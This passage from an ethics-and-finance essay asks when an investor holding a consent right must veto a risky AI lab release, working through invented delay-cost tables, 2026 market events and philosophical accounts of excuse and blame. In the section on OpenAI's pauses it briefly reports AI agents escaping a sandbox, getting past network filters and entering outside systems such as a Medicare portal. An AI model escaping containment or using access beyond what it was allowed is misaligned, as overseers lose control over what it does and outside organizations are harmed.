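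Ten days later, SoftBank's shares rose more than 7% at one point. wallstreetONLINE's *SoftBank-Aktie schießt nach oben* (2026) links the rise to the company's announcement of $11.1 billion in new bonds, partly to pay for OpenAI. Investors may have stopped worrying about a slowdown, or they may have been relieved that SoftBank could still borrow. The shares ended September higher than they began it, though not necessarily as high as just before the fall.

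Much bigger losses came afterwards, and reports gave other reasons for them. Business Standard's *SoftBank Group's market value halves from its peak as AI fears grow* (2026) found the shares down more than 30% in October alone, and 50% below their June high. It attributed the fall to rising borrowing costs, distress in the bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, and cheaper Chinese rivals to OpenAI. On November 25 the shares fell 15% to their lowest since July 2025. By then SoftBank had reported a quarterly loss of $7.1 billion, and Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026) also mentions a drop at Arm, SoftBank's chip-design company, and Anthropic's unsteady first week on the stock market. On December 4 the shares swung from a 15% gain to an 8.5% loss, as 每日经济新闻's *软银集团股价最新下跌8.5%，此前一度上涨高达15%* (2026) reports.

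A 13% fall after a startling weekend is not unusual for a stock this volatile. Worries about a slowdown may have contributed to the long decline, but the worst month began just as OpenAI resumed training its best models.

SoftBank's debts affect how much a delay can hurt it. Suppose the fund in the worked example had borrowed $2.5 billion against its $5 billion stake. A 10% fall in the lab's value would still cost it $500 million, but that would be a fifth of what it owned after subtracting its debt, instead of a tenth. If the lender then demanded repayment and the fund had to sell at the low price, a loss that might have lasted a few weeks would become permanent.

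On the second view, the fund gets a higher multiplier for a more serious loss. But a fund that borrows heavily to bet on one lab has taken an undue risk, as Bob did with his Bugatti, so its debts shouldn't excuse it from much.

### OpenAI's pauses and its postponed listing

OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models twice in two months. It paused frontier training on August 18 and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company ran it, according to Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios reported that day that the company had announced a two-week pause covering some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

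The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in training found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

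If the first pause ran its full two weeks, the two pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year. Investors probably lost much less than 7% of a year's profit, because a lab can keep selling finished models while it stops training new ones. It can also use the staff and chips for safety research that it would have had to do eventually.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) measures the loss in time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have together set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Parrack concludes that a steadier pace might slow the United States little or not at all overall, because it would avoid some of these setbacks.

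If that is right, a veto costs less than it appears to, because a lab that doesn't delay will sometimes have an accident and then a longer delay. But accidents have to be very frequent or very expensive before avoiding them covers the cost of a veto. Suppose a hurried release has a 1 in 5 chance of an accident that costs the lab 15% of its value, and more tests would halve that chance. Halving it is worth 1.5% of the lab's value, or $75 million to the fund. Since the veto has only an even chance of holding, the expected benefit is half of that, which reduces the fund's expected loss from $500 million to about $463 million.

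Parrack's argument works better for a lab whose accidents have become routine. OpenAI's agents had also entered other systems, including a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents.

Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 in an interview published the same day as Amodei's essay. He called it an "ill-advised moment" and said OpenAI had a lot to do first on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The decision makes investors' shares harder to sell but doesn't take any away.

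An investor with no debts can wait, but waiting is more expensive for SoftBank, which had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI by October for about 13% of the company. It has borrowed instead of selling shares, and on its two loans of $10 billion and $11.87 billion alone, each percentage point of interest costs about $219 million a year. Still, nobody can say that the postponement lost money overall, because the autumn was a bad time for AI shares and OpenAI might have sold its own too cheaply.

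### Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits

Anthropic gave up business by refusing the US government's terms. It had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would not accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of military work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web (2026), *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

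The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings.

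Losing the appeal did not seem to deter investors. Less than two months later, on November 19, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a first-day rise of 17% that valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it.

Refusing may have cost investors a lot, but nobody can observe what Anthropic would have been worth with the military's business and goodwill. If the dispute lowered the company's value by 1%, or $17.5 billion, an investor with a tenth of the shares would have lost $1.75 billion, more than three times the fund's loss in the worked example. A 1% difference would be undetectable in a share price that moved 17% in a day.

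Anthropic is also a single case, and people know about it because it succeeded. A small lab that lost its main customer over a similar principle might have closed. Anthropic was growing fast for other reasons and could afford to lose a customer that most startups could not. Its refusal may even have helped sales to people who prefer a lab with limits, but that would not help an investor in a little-known lab.

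The case also differs from a blocked release, which delays a product for all customers. Anthropic refused to allow certain uses by one customer and kept selling its models to everyone else. The nearest equivalent for an investor would be to demand that the lab exclude particular uses, which may often cost less than blocking a release.

### Losing ground to rivals

A lab that stops alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, made a similar argument about countries on the day Amodei's essay came out, saying a slowdown would let adversaries without those scruples catch up. Berkowitz also quotes him daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to win rules that favor established companies.

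Amodei largely concedes the point about adversaries. He accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, Chinese projects will pull ahead and threaten national security. For the same reason, he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's government rejected the plan, so Amodei's third step looks distant.

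The lead is short when measured by comparing models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a longer gap for hacking and other security tasks. Labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between labs may differ from both figures.

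Parrack thinks the lead in computing power matters more. The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, an American lab that stopped research for three months would lose three months of ground to a Chinese lab and regain it in a little over three months of full-speed work (3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 3.3).

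That is probably too optimistic. If American research were 1.9 times as fast, the American lead should have grown by almost a year every year, but it is still only a few months. Parrack suggests this is partly because Chinese developers can copy American models or steal their secrets. But if copying keeps them close, a three-month delay also gives them less to copy.

An investor's veto over a release raises a different problem from the one Sacks and Amodei discuss. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean slowing research while continuing to release models. A veto delays the release, but the lab can keep improving the model in private. The country therefore loses less of its lead than it would in a research pause of the same length, but the lab can lose more sales.

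Customers are also more likely to go to another American lab than to a Chinese one, although Business Standard reports that OpenAI now faces Chinese models with similar performance at a lower price. The fund is hurt equally whether a customer leaves for an American lab or a Chinese one. For the public, a move to another American lab mostly transfers money, as in the first view's calculation, while a move to a Chinese lab might also reduce security.

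So the national argument is a weak reason for one fund to sign when refusing would cause a single delay of a few weeks. It is a better reason against a policy under which investors blocked every American release for longer than the lead lasts.

### Costing a delay before the launch

Sharma says that before each launch, boards should estimate the cost of a 90-day delay. Sharma describes this delay as a stress test, not a universal standard, meant to show whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. A board that finds this out only in the week of the launch has in practice already decided to go ahead.

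Sharma adds two conditions. The board should decide in advance who can order a pause, what evidence triggers it and what must change before work restarts. Anyone who overrides the pause should record the reasons before the release. Managers who bypass a safeguard should also face consequences, starting with a prompt report to the responsible board committee.

The table applies the test to the $50 billion lab in the worked example. All the figures are invented. They are based on the new model earning $4 billion a year, so a 90-day delay would postpone about $1 billion of that.

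| Cost of a 90-day delay | Lab | Fund's 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| New model's earnings postponed | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Computing power reserved for the launch | $300 million | $30 million |
| Extra tests and payments to customers with delivery dates | $200 million | $20 million |
| **Total if every customer waits** | **$1.5 billion** | **$150 million** |
| Customers who leave and don't return | $3.5 billion | $350 million |
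| **Total in the worked example** | **$5 billion** | **$500 million** |

Less than a third of the $500 million loss comes from the delay itself, and the rest depends on what customers do. If they all wait, the fund loses $150 million, equivalent to 15 lives. If only the fund's own loss counts and there is no multiplier, it would then have to block even the release with a 1 in 10,000 risk, which it could allow if blocking meant losing $500 million. With a multiplier of 10, its loss would count as 150 lives instead of 500, so it would have to block the release with a 1 in 1,000 risk as well, unless the other shareholders' losses offset too much of the benefit.

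The fund could ask for this calculation when it first invests, and again before every large release. A lab has a reason to exaggerate the bottom half of the table, because an investor who believes every customer will leave is unlikely to refuse consent. The fund should therefore ask which customers have contracts that let them leave, and how many left after earlier delays. A lab that has never delayed anything can only guess at its estimate.

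### Which losses last

Most of the labs' 2026 losses from stopping seem to have been temporary. Training resumed after 11 days, SoftBank's shares rose again within two weeks of the September fall, and OpenAI can still list its shares later. Other losses can outlast the delay, and some are gains for someone else.

| Loss to the investor | Does it end when the delay ends? | Does somebody else gain it? |
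|---|---|---|
| Fall in share price on the news | Often, unless the investor has to sell | Only if the investor sells, to the buyer |
| Idle chips and continuing bills | Yes | Suppliers still receive their money |
| Postponed sales | Mostly | Partly, if customers buy elsewhere for a while |
| Customers who switch for good | No | Yes, the rival |
| Lost contract with an angry customer or lab | Not necessarily | Usually another supplier |
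| Staff who leave | No | Partly, their new employer |

A contract that moves to a rival is barely a loss on the impartial view but a full loss on the second view. People who say that a veto "costs $5 billion" should therefore say which kind of loss they mean.

Anthropic's listing makes better evidence of what delays cost investors possible, because a delay at Anthropic will now move a public share price. An analyst could compare Anthropic's shares with those of chipmakers and other AI companies on the day it announces a delay, and subtract the movement they have in common. If the shares typically move 5% in a day for unrelated reasons, detecting an effect of 1% would take about 100 announcements, since the average of 100 such days still varies by about half a percentage point. Anthropic is unlikely to announce that many delays, but detecting an effect of 5% would take only about four.

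More announcements alone wouldn't show how much a veto costs investors, because a lab that delays a model for safety reasons tells the market both that the revenue will come later and that the model is more dangerous than people thought. The share price may fall because of the danger, which the veto revealed but didn't cause. To separate the two effects, an analyst would have to compare safety delays with delays for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips.

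Labs have the most useful figures. They know how many customers left during a delay, how many came back, and what their finance departments had predicted. If labs published those numbers for each postponed release, investors could replace the invented $3.5 billion with a real figure. Funds could help by disclosing the cases in which they made consent conditional on safety tests, including those where the lab agreed without objecting.

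## When refusing to block is blameless, and when it is not

An investor may know what a delay would cost and still let a dangerous release go ahead. If people die, the investor can argue either that it had no duty to use its veto or that it had a duty but has an excuse for not fulfilling it.

The defense a fund relies on affects what it should do afterward. A fund that had no duty to block the decision may regret the deaths but has nothing to make up for, but a fund that had a duty and a good excuse has still failed the people who died. It should probably help to repair the harm and change whatever led to the mistake.

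### Wrong but not to blame

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arneson distinguishes wrong acts from blameworthy ones. In his view, someone who does wrong isn't to blame if he couldn't have known it was wrong, or if he was following the rules it was best for him to follow.

Suppose a fund has a rule to block any release that outside testers rate as riskier than 1 in 1,000. The rule is sensible because partners guess badly under pressure. The testers then rate a release at 1 in 5,000 when the true risk is 1 in 100. The fund should have blocked that release, but nobody can fairly blame it for approving it.

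Critics reply that people who find morality too demanding are asking what they must do, and that telling them they will be forgiven doesn't answer that question. The critics are right about a fund that hasn't yet decided whether to block. A partner who thinks "we ought to block this, but nobody will blame us if we don't" no longer has an excuse, because he knows what he ought to do.

### Whether losing money is an excuse

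Ignorance is the easiest excuse to accept. An investor is more likely to say that it knew the danger but that refusing consent was too hard. Arneson, in *Description of Research*, gives this some support. He suggests that the more difficult and onerous it is to will what is right, the less undeserving a person is for failing to do so. Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, likewise argues that blame depends partly on how difficult the right act is and partly on how much it makes the person sacrifice. (Some philosophers deny that difficulty reduces blame at all.)

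Withholding a signature takes little effort, so the fund's only excuse for not blocking is the money it would lose. But the limit on how much the fund must lose already accounts for that loss. If the same loss also excused the fund completely, the duty would never have any effect.

Even when consenting is wrong, the loss an investor would take by blocking can reduce the blame. Suppose two funds wrongly consent to a release with a 1 in 100 risk, one to avoid losing $500 million and the other to avoid losing $5 million. The second fund is more to blame, though neither is blameless.

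Erin Kelly's *What Is an Excuse* (2018) explains why some pressures excuse more than others. According to Kelly, when we blame someone, we judge him morally unreliable and attribute this to something lasting in his character. If so, giving in to a pressure that almost no one could resist reveals little about a person. Investors face the prospect of a lower return every day, so a fund that gives in to it will probably do so again.

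Criminal law is stricter. Duress is a defense for someone who commits a crime because another person threatened him. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote as a guide for US states, limits the defense to threats of unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. English courts require a threat of death or serious injury. A bookkeeper who falsifies accounts because his boss threatens to fire him cannot claim duress, however badly he needs the job. If financial loss were a defense, it would excuse most fraud, since people who commit fraud would usually have less money if they were honest.

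Under the contract law doctrine of economic duress, a company that signs a contract under illegitimate commercial pressure, with no practical alternative, can sometimes persuade a court to set the contract aside. That doesn't excuse either party for harming anyone else. A fund that a lab had bullied into consenting to a release might get its consent annulled, provided it went to court before the release.

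Moral blame comes in degrees, so it can be more finely graded than a criminal verdict. A founder's aunt who put her house into the lab's first shares, and would be homeless if they collapsed, deserves more sympathy than a pension manager who would miss his target for the year.

### "The loss would have ruined us"

The threat of ruin can justify signing as well as excuse it. On the second view, with a multiplier of 30 for a ruinous loss, an individual who would lose everything by refusing may sign if the risk is 1 in 1,000 but ought to refuse if it is 1 in 100. Few people would manage to refuse, though, and someone who signs to escape destitution is much less to blame than a rich fund that signs to protect its profits.

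A fund's closure seldom ruins its partners and clients in this sense, because they usually risk only what they put in and keep their homes and other savings. Many funds close every year, and few people would say their owners were entitled to endanger strangers to prevent it.

Debt makes ruin more likely. If the fund had borrowed $4.5 billion to buy its $5 billion stake, a 10% fall in the lab's value would wipe out its own money. If ruin raised the multiplier from 3 to 30, the fund would have to use its veto only if doing so saved at least 1,500 lives, rather than 150. Just by taking out a loan, the fund would be allowed to let many more people die.

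The Model Penal Code denies the defense of duress to anyone who recklessly put himself in a situation where threats were probable. An investor that borrows on SoftBank's scale to buy into an AI lab is in a similar position, because it knows the lab may one day build something too dangerous to release.

Borrowers who couldn't have foreseen the choice deserve more leniency. Someone might have mortgaged his house in 2018 to back a small software company that only later began to build powerful models. But once the danger became clear, he could have sold some shares to pay off the loan, or given his consent right to an investor without debts. If he did neither, his ruin is partly the result of a choice he made knowing the danger.

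### "The risk looked small"

A fund may honestly underestimate the danger. If competent testers had full access to the model and put the risk at 1 in 100,000, a fund that relied on them isn't to blame for missing a flaw they also missed. The fund also isn't to blame if the lab gave it false results.

A fund that never read the testers' report can also say truthfully that it didn't know. The philosopher Holly Smith called an earlier choice that leaves someone ignorant later a "benighting" act. Philosophers disagree about how far the blame extends. Some think the fund is to blame only for not reading the report, since it signed in good faith. Others think it is also to blame for the release, which reading the report would have prevented. On either view, the fund is to blame for something despite its ignorance.

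The duty to find out is often stronger than the duty to block. Suppose the fund believes the risk is 1 in 10,000, so that it doesn't have to use its veto. An outside review would cost $1 million, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that it would show the risk to be 1 in 100. The fund would then use its veto, which would save 2,500 lives on average. So ordering the review saves 125 lives in expectation:

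2,500 × 1/20 = 125.

The review costs the fund an expected $26 million, from the fee and a 1 in 20 chance of losing $500 million. With a multiplier of 10, that counts as 26 lives. The fund therefore has to pay for the review even though, based on what it knows so far, it is allowed to consent to the release.

For its error to be honest, the fund must also check good news as carefully as bad news. Before a fund buys shares, it normally checks a startup's revenue claims with customers and accountants. If it accepts a two-page safety summary without asking who wrote it, it applies a lower standard to the claim that saves it $500 million.

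### "The lab threatened to cut us out"

Founders who need an investor's consent may threaten to restructure the company without it. A real threat can make a veto less likely to work and more expensive, so it may remove the investor's duty to block. If the duty remains, the threat is a weaker excuse for not blocking, because criminal law disregards economic threats of this kind.

The threat may also be smaller than it sounds. If the lab gets round the veto and sells $12.5 billion of new shares at a fair price, only to other investors, it is worth $62.5 billion afterwards. The fund's stake falls from 10% to 8% but is still worth $5 billion, so the fund has lost only the chance to buy more shares.

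To punish the fund, the lab would have to sell new shares cheaply. At half price, the new investors would get a third of the company, and the fund's stake would be worth about $4.2 billion, a loss of $833 million. But every other existing shareholder, including the founders, would also lose a sixth of the value of their stake. The founders could carry out the threat without hurting themselves only if they received some of the cheap shares.

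Suppose the fund believes them anyway and expects to lose $833 million on top of the original $500 million. The total is equivalent to 133 lives. At a 1 in 1,000 risk and with a multiplier of 2, it counts as 267 lives, slightly more than the 250 that the veto saves, so the threat justifies signing. At a 1 in 100 risk, it counts as only 1,333 lives even with a multiplier of 10, far fewer than the 2,500 that the veto saves, so the fund must still refuse to sign.

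A lab that threatens an investor for asking about safety also gives the investor a reason to distrust the lab's estimate of the risk. The investor should write down the threat and tell the other directors, since it would lose almost nothing by doing so. If it signs without telling anyone, it gives up the easiest way it had to protect the public.

### "We were saving our influence"

Even on the first view, a fund may sometimes let one risky release through so that it can stop a worse one. Suppose fighting the 1 in 1,000 release would cost the fund its board seat and most of its consent rights, and so cut its chance of blocking a future release from 50% to 10%. If a release with a 1 in 100 risk came along, that would mean saving 500 lives instead of 2,500. Vetoing now saves 250 lives, so waiting is better if the chance of such a release is more than 1 in 8, since

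2,000 × 1/8 = 250.

The calculation assumes that the fund would use its veto when the time came. If there is only a 50% chance that it would, waiting is better only if the chance of the worse release coming along is above 1 in 4.

Barry and Øverland (2014), in *The Implications of Failing to Assist*, consider Bill, who can save a drowning child now at little sacrifice but decides to save her later, knowing that the sacrifice will then be greater. They think he may do nothing wrong if the delay doesn't add to her danger or distress. But he can't later refuse because the sacrifice has become too great, since he was allowed to wait only on the understanding that he would accept it.

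The fund's position is worse than Bill's, since the release it lets through puts people at risk immediately. It has to justify that risk by the lives it will save later, and it should accept Bill's commitment as well. If the fund signs today to protect its influence, it can't refuse to use that influence next year because doing so would cost too much.

If the fund had a plan, it would have written down, before the vote, which test results would make it refuse consent and how much it was prepared to lose. It would have told its clients or another investor, so that somebody could hold it to the plan. It would also have used its influence in the meantime, for instance to get earlier access to test results. If a release then met its written conditions for refusing and it consented anyway, people would have good reason to stop believing in the plan.

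### "Cheaper steps were enough"

Sometimes the fund can get much of the benefit of a veto for far less money. In the second view's example, two weeks of extra tests would cost the fund $50 million and save 100 lives, while a veto would cost $500 million and save 250. The veto would save 150 more lives for another $450 million. That sum is equivalent to 45 lives, or 90 with a multiplier of 2, so a fund with a multiplier that low can't stop at the tests. With the example's multiplier of 10, the sum is equivalent to 450 lives, so asking for the tests is enough.

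A cheap step helps only if it can change what the lab does. If the fund agrees to the financing on condition that outsiders review the model, it should say in advance which findings would make it refuse, and it should see the results before it signs. A review finished after the release may help with the next model, but it doesn't protect anyone from this one. A letter of concern sent with the signed consent form achieves even less.

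Suppose the fund did too little but more than anyone else. *Impermissible Yet Praiseworthy* discusses a person who ought to be vegan but becomes a vegetarian who still eats dairy. Stopping there is wrong, but blaming the person may do harm. That harm doesn't settle whether the person deserves blame.

The same applies to a fund that won a two-week delay when it should have used its veto. If critics treat it as harshly as they treat investors who did nothing, other funds may conclude that trying isn't worthwhile. That is a reason to criticize the fund gently, but it doesn't show that two weeks were enough.

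### An earlier chance that cost less

An investor's duty can also grow because of something it failed to do earlier. Barry and Øverland argue that their moderate limit on what a bystander must give up rises once he has passed up an easy rescue.

Suppose Bill must make a sacrifice of up to 10 units to save a child in the water. He could throw her a float, a sacrifice of 1, but he doesn't. The current carries her into rough water, where rescuing her would require a sacrifice of 15. Someone who had just arrived could refuse, because 15 is more than 10. Bill's position is different, since the child is in rough water partly because he didn't throw the float.

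The simplest way to calculate Bill's new limit is to add the amount by which he fell short, 10 − 1 = 9, to the original 10. That gives 19, so he must accept the loss of 15. Barry and Øverland think this is too crude. If the first rescue would have meant losing exactly 10, his shortfall would be zero, yet ignoring the child should still count against him. And if he could have saved her by pressing a button beside his teacup, his limit should rise to much more than double. But they also think a person should not ordinarily have to lose more than the victim stands to lose, so someone who repeatedly fails to keep Jill's suit dry never has to accept a serious injury to save it.

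The encyclopedia entry applies this idea to the multiplier. Someone who has wrongly favored himself for years may no longer be entitled to give his own interests so much extra weight. The entry suggests that people who retire after working mostly for themselves and then take up charity work may be responding to this. It also sets a limit, since no history of selfishness obliges a person to die to save two others.

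Suppose the fund's multiplier is 10 and the risk is 1 in 1,000. The veto saves 250 lives, worth $2.5 billion, so the fund must accept a loss of up to a tenth of that, or $250 million. The veto would cost it $500 million, so it may decline to use it. But suppose the fund could have insisted on tests in the spring, before the lab had promised the model to customers. The tests would have saved the same 250 lives and cost the fund only $20 million, and the fund knew this but said nothing.

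The fund fell short by $230 million, which raises its limit from $250 million to $480 million, $20 million less than the veto costs. But Barry and Øverland think that a very large shortfall should raise the limit by more than the shortfall itself, so the fund would probably have to block the release after all. Because it stayed silent in the spring, it would have lost the permission to refuse that a newcomer with the same shares would still have.

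The fund's limit shouldn't rise if it had no way of knowing about the danger in the spring. If it had asked for the tests and the lab had refused, the money and effort it spent would count in its favor, provided the failure wasn't its own fault. The argument for a higher limit is also weaker when the earlier chance concerned a different model, because that failure didn't endanger the people now at risk. But it still applies if the earlier failure made the later veto more expensive, perhaps because the lab learned that the fund always signs.

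### What others may impose

Barry and Øverland also think that others may force Bill to bear a loss he was already required to accept, minus the hardship that the force itself causes. If Bill is too selfish to press the button, others may even injure him severely to make him press it. If five people could have saved the child and all refused, others may impose the whole loss on one of them, up to the total that the five were required to bear. He could then seek compensation from the other four.

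In *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities*, Burri and Christie compare two cases in which a mudslide threatens two villagers. In one, a bystander could warn the villagers but doesn't bother. In the other, a person sets off the mudslide by crossing a path he should have kept off. Most philosophers think others may use much more force against the person who crosses the path. Burri and Christie think that if he and the bystander are both culpable, others may harm each of them to the same degree, which could include killing them if that were the only way to save the villagers.

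Burri and Christie accept that the duty to warn is less demanding in advance, because people need room to live their own lives. But they argue that the bystander could have kept that room by giving the warning when it was only a small burden, so he can't complain of losing it after he refused. It is fairer for him to bear the extra burden than for the villagers to die. Victor Tadros, who defends a more moderate view, worries that people's freedom would be too fragile if an understandable failure to help could make them liable to be killed. Burri and Christie answer that real difficulty usually excuses people, and that their argument applies only to those without an excuse.

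Tadros's worry is serious when the penalty is death, but nobody needs to use force against a fund. A government could make it pay for the tests, or transfer its consent right to someone more willing to use it. The argument is most persuasive for measures like these, which take money from a party that could have avoided the loss for a small fraction of that amount. But it gives no official the legal power to impose them, and a penalty that no law had announced would be unfair for other reasons.

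The fund also shouldn't be the first to bear the loss. Arneson argues that when someone has to suffer serious harm, it should fall on a person who is seriously culpable, and significantly more culpable than anyone else involved. He adds that the culpable person could be a bystander. At an AI lab, it would more often be a manager who hid the test results or overruled the safety staff.

Barry and Øverland warn that outsiders rarely know why someone failed to help, and that even slight confusion on Bill's part would reduce what others are permitted to do to him. If a fund recorded its reasons for signing at the time, people can judge it fairly without having to choose between its later account and their own suspicions.

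### The five views side by side

The table shows whether the fund in the worked example must block the release under each of the five views, assuming that rivals gain what the lab's other shareholders lose, that the fund alone holds the consent right, and that a failed veto achieves nothing. Because only this fund can block, its fair share is the whole loss, so the third view gives the same answers as the second.

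| View | Even chance that the veto holds: 1 in 10,000 risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 5% chance that the veto holds: 1 in 10,000 risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives the veto saves | 25 | 250 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
| First: accept almost any loss | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Second and third, multiplier of 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Second and third, multiplier of 10 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
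| Fourth: clients' money | Forbidden | Forbidden | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fifth: futility, multiplier of 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fifth: futility, multiplier of 10 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Under every view, the fund must block a release with a 1 in 100 risk if the veto has an even chance of holding. No view requires a veto at a 1 in 10,000 risk, or at a 1 in 1,000 risk if the veto will almost certainly fail. The views differ in the other two columns, where the veto saves 250 lives.

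The fourth view's "Yes" is the least secure because it depends on the invented 20% fall in the clients' savings. An 8% fall would still give a "Yes", but if the fall were much smaller, a manager who considered only returns would sign, even though the clients themselves would have had a duty to block. The third view's answers could change if the fund also lost a contract.

The choice between a multiplier of 2 and one of 10 matters only if rivals gain most of what the other shareholders lose. If that money is destroyed instead, no view requires a veto in either disputed column, and both multipliers lead to the same answers throughout the table. A fund and its critics would therefore do better to argue about the size of the risk and where the lab's customers would go.

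Counting the delay that a failed veto causes makes the fund's duty stronger. Suppose, as in the fifth view's example, that the lab takes long enough to get around the veto for testers to do a tenth of the good that a successful veto would do. At a 1 in 100 risk, a veto with only a 5% chance of holding would then save 725 lives on average. That is enough to require the veto even with a multiplier of 10, as long as rivals gain what the other shareholders lose.

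Doubt about which view is right can also be an excuse. Burri and Christie point out that it isn't always clear what a duty to help amounts to, and that this difficulty can excuse people when it is genuine. A fund that thought carefully about a release with a 1 in 1,000 risk, settled on a multiplier of 10 and signed may have been mistaken, but it would be harsh to blame it much. A fund that knew the risk was 1 in 100 and had an even chance of stopping the release doesn't have this excuse, because it would have had to block on any of these views.
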